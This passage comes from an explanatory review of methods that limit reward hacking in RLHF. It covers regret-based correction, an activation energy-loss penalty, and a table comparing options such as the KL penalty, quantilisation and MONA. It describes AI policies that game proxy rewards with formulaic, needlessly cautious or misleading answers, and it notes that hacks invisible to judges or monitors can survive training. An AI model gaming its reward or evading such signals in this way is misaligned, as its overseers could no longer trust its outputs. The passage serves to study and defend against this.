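To keep this small, the policy has to give some probability to every response that scores nearly as well as the best. In the three-response example, C leads B by 6 points, so with δ = 6 the policy still always answers C. With δ = 10 it answers C 90% of the time and B 10%. With δ = 20 it answers A 20% of the time, B 25% and C 55%.

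If C in this example is really worth −5, its score is wrong by 13 points. Even a developer who knew the size of the error and set δ = 13 would get a policy that answers C at least two-thirds of the time, because the method treats an error in C's score as no more likely than an error in A's or B's. A KL penalty at least discourages C, because the reference rarely gives it. In theory, as δ grows, the policy approaches equal probability for every possible response, so a language model would produce mostly gibberish.

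In practice, the method adds a small bonus to GRPO's reward and has no KL penalty in the objective, though Wang and colleagues use the KL distance to measure drift when they adjust δ during training. Their best version reached a peak gold reward of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for proximal policy optimisation. Standard robust optimisation, which maximises the worst-case score instead of minimising the worst-case regret, peaked at 0.79. These gains are useful, but they are measured at each run's peak, which a developer can't identify without a gold reward.

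### Signals from inside the model

All these methods evaluate a policy using its responses or their probabilities. In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead use the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes for each token. They add up the absolute values of the activations entering the final layer and subtract the same sum for those leaving it. They call the difference *energy loss* and average it over the tokens of a response.

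Energy loss rose during reinforcement learning in all the models they tested, and it rose most in responses that GPT-4 had identified as reward hacking. They therefore replaced the KL penalty with

reward − η × | energy loss of the original model − energy loss of the policy |,

where η is the penalty strength. GPT-4 compared the resulting 8-billion-parameter model's answers with those of a model trained under a KL penalty. On questions that tested helpfulness, the new method won 59% of comparisons and lost 11%. On summaries it won 57% and lost 18%. It also came out ahead of the KL penalty with a second, 7-billion-parameter model, usually by smaller margins.

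Miao and colleagues partly explain this by proving that, under certain assumptions, higher energy loss lowers the limit on how much a response can depend on its prompt. The signal should therefore be most useful against formulaic answers, such as those that are needlessly long or cautious whatever the question. There is less reason to expect it to catch a misleading argument that closely follows the passage it discusses. Like the KL penalty, this penalty measures a difference from the original model, but it compares one internal quantity instead of the probabilities of text.

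This analysis counted only hacks that GPT-4 recognised, so we can learn little from it about hacks that judges miss. Training against an internal signal also carries the risk that Farquhar and colleagues described for weak monitors, because the training doesn't remove hacks that leave the signal unchanged.

### Comparing the options

The table includes three methods from earlier sections: the χ² penalty on occupancy, MONA, and the imitator that asks for help. Several options make the reward or the training more reliable without addressing any of Farquhar and colleagues' three concerns. A developer can combine some of them, for example by repairing a checker and measuring the KL distance.

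| Option | What it uses | What the developer must know to set it | Danger, difficulty of supervision or surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty towards a reference | Probabilities of text under the policy and the reference | A good strength, usually found with a trusted score | Surprise, in part; only a loose limit on rare dangers |
| Checkable reward, no penalty | Whether the result passes a check | Whether the checker accepts only correct results | Difficulty of supervision, where a reliable check exists |
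| Limit on drift from the sampling policy | Probabilities under the current policy and the one that generated the responses | How much drift makes training unstable | None |
| Quantilisation | The reference's responses, ranked by proxy reward | The reference's rate of harm, and how large a multiple of it is acceptable | Danger, by limiting how much likelier any harm can become; surprise, in part |
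| Pessimistic reward model | Human comparisons and the responses that score highest | How much pessimism to apply | None directly; it lowers scores that the data doesn't support |
| Regret-based correction | Proxy scores and the policy's probabilities | How large the errors in the scores could be | None |
| Energy-loss penalty | Activations in the final layer | A good strength, and whether the hacks change the signal | None directly; it may catch formulaic answers |
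| χ² penalty on occupancy | How often the policy reaches each situation | The correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference | Danger, if the description of situations includes what matters |
| MONA | An overseer's approval of each step | How large a step the overseer can judge | Difficulty of supervision, for hacks that take several steps |
| Imitator that asks for help | Agreement among plausible models of the demonstrator | A lower limit on the true model's initial weight | Surprise |
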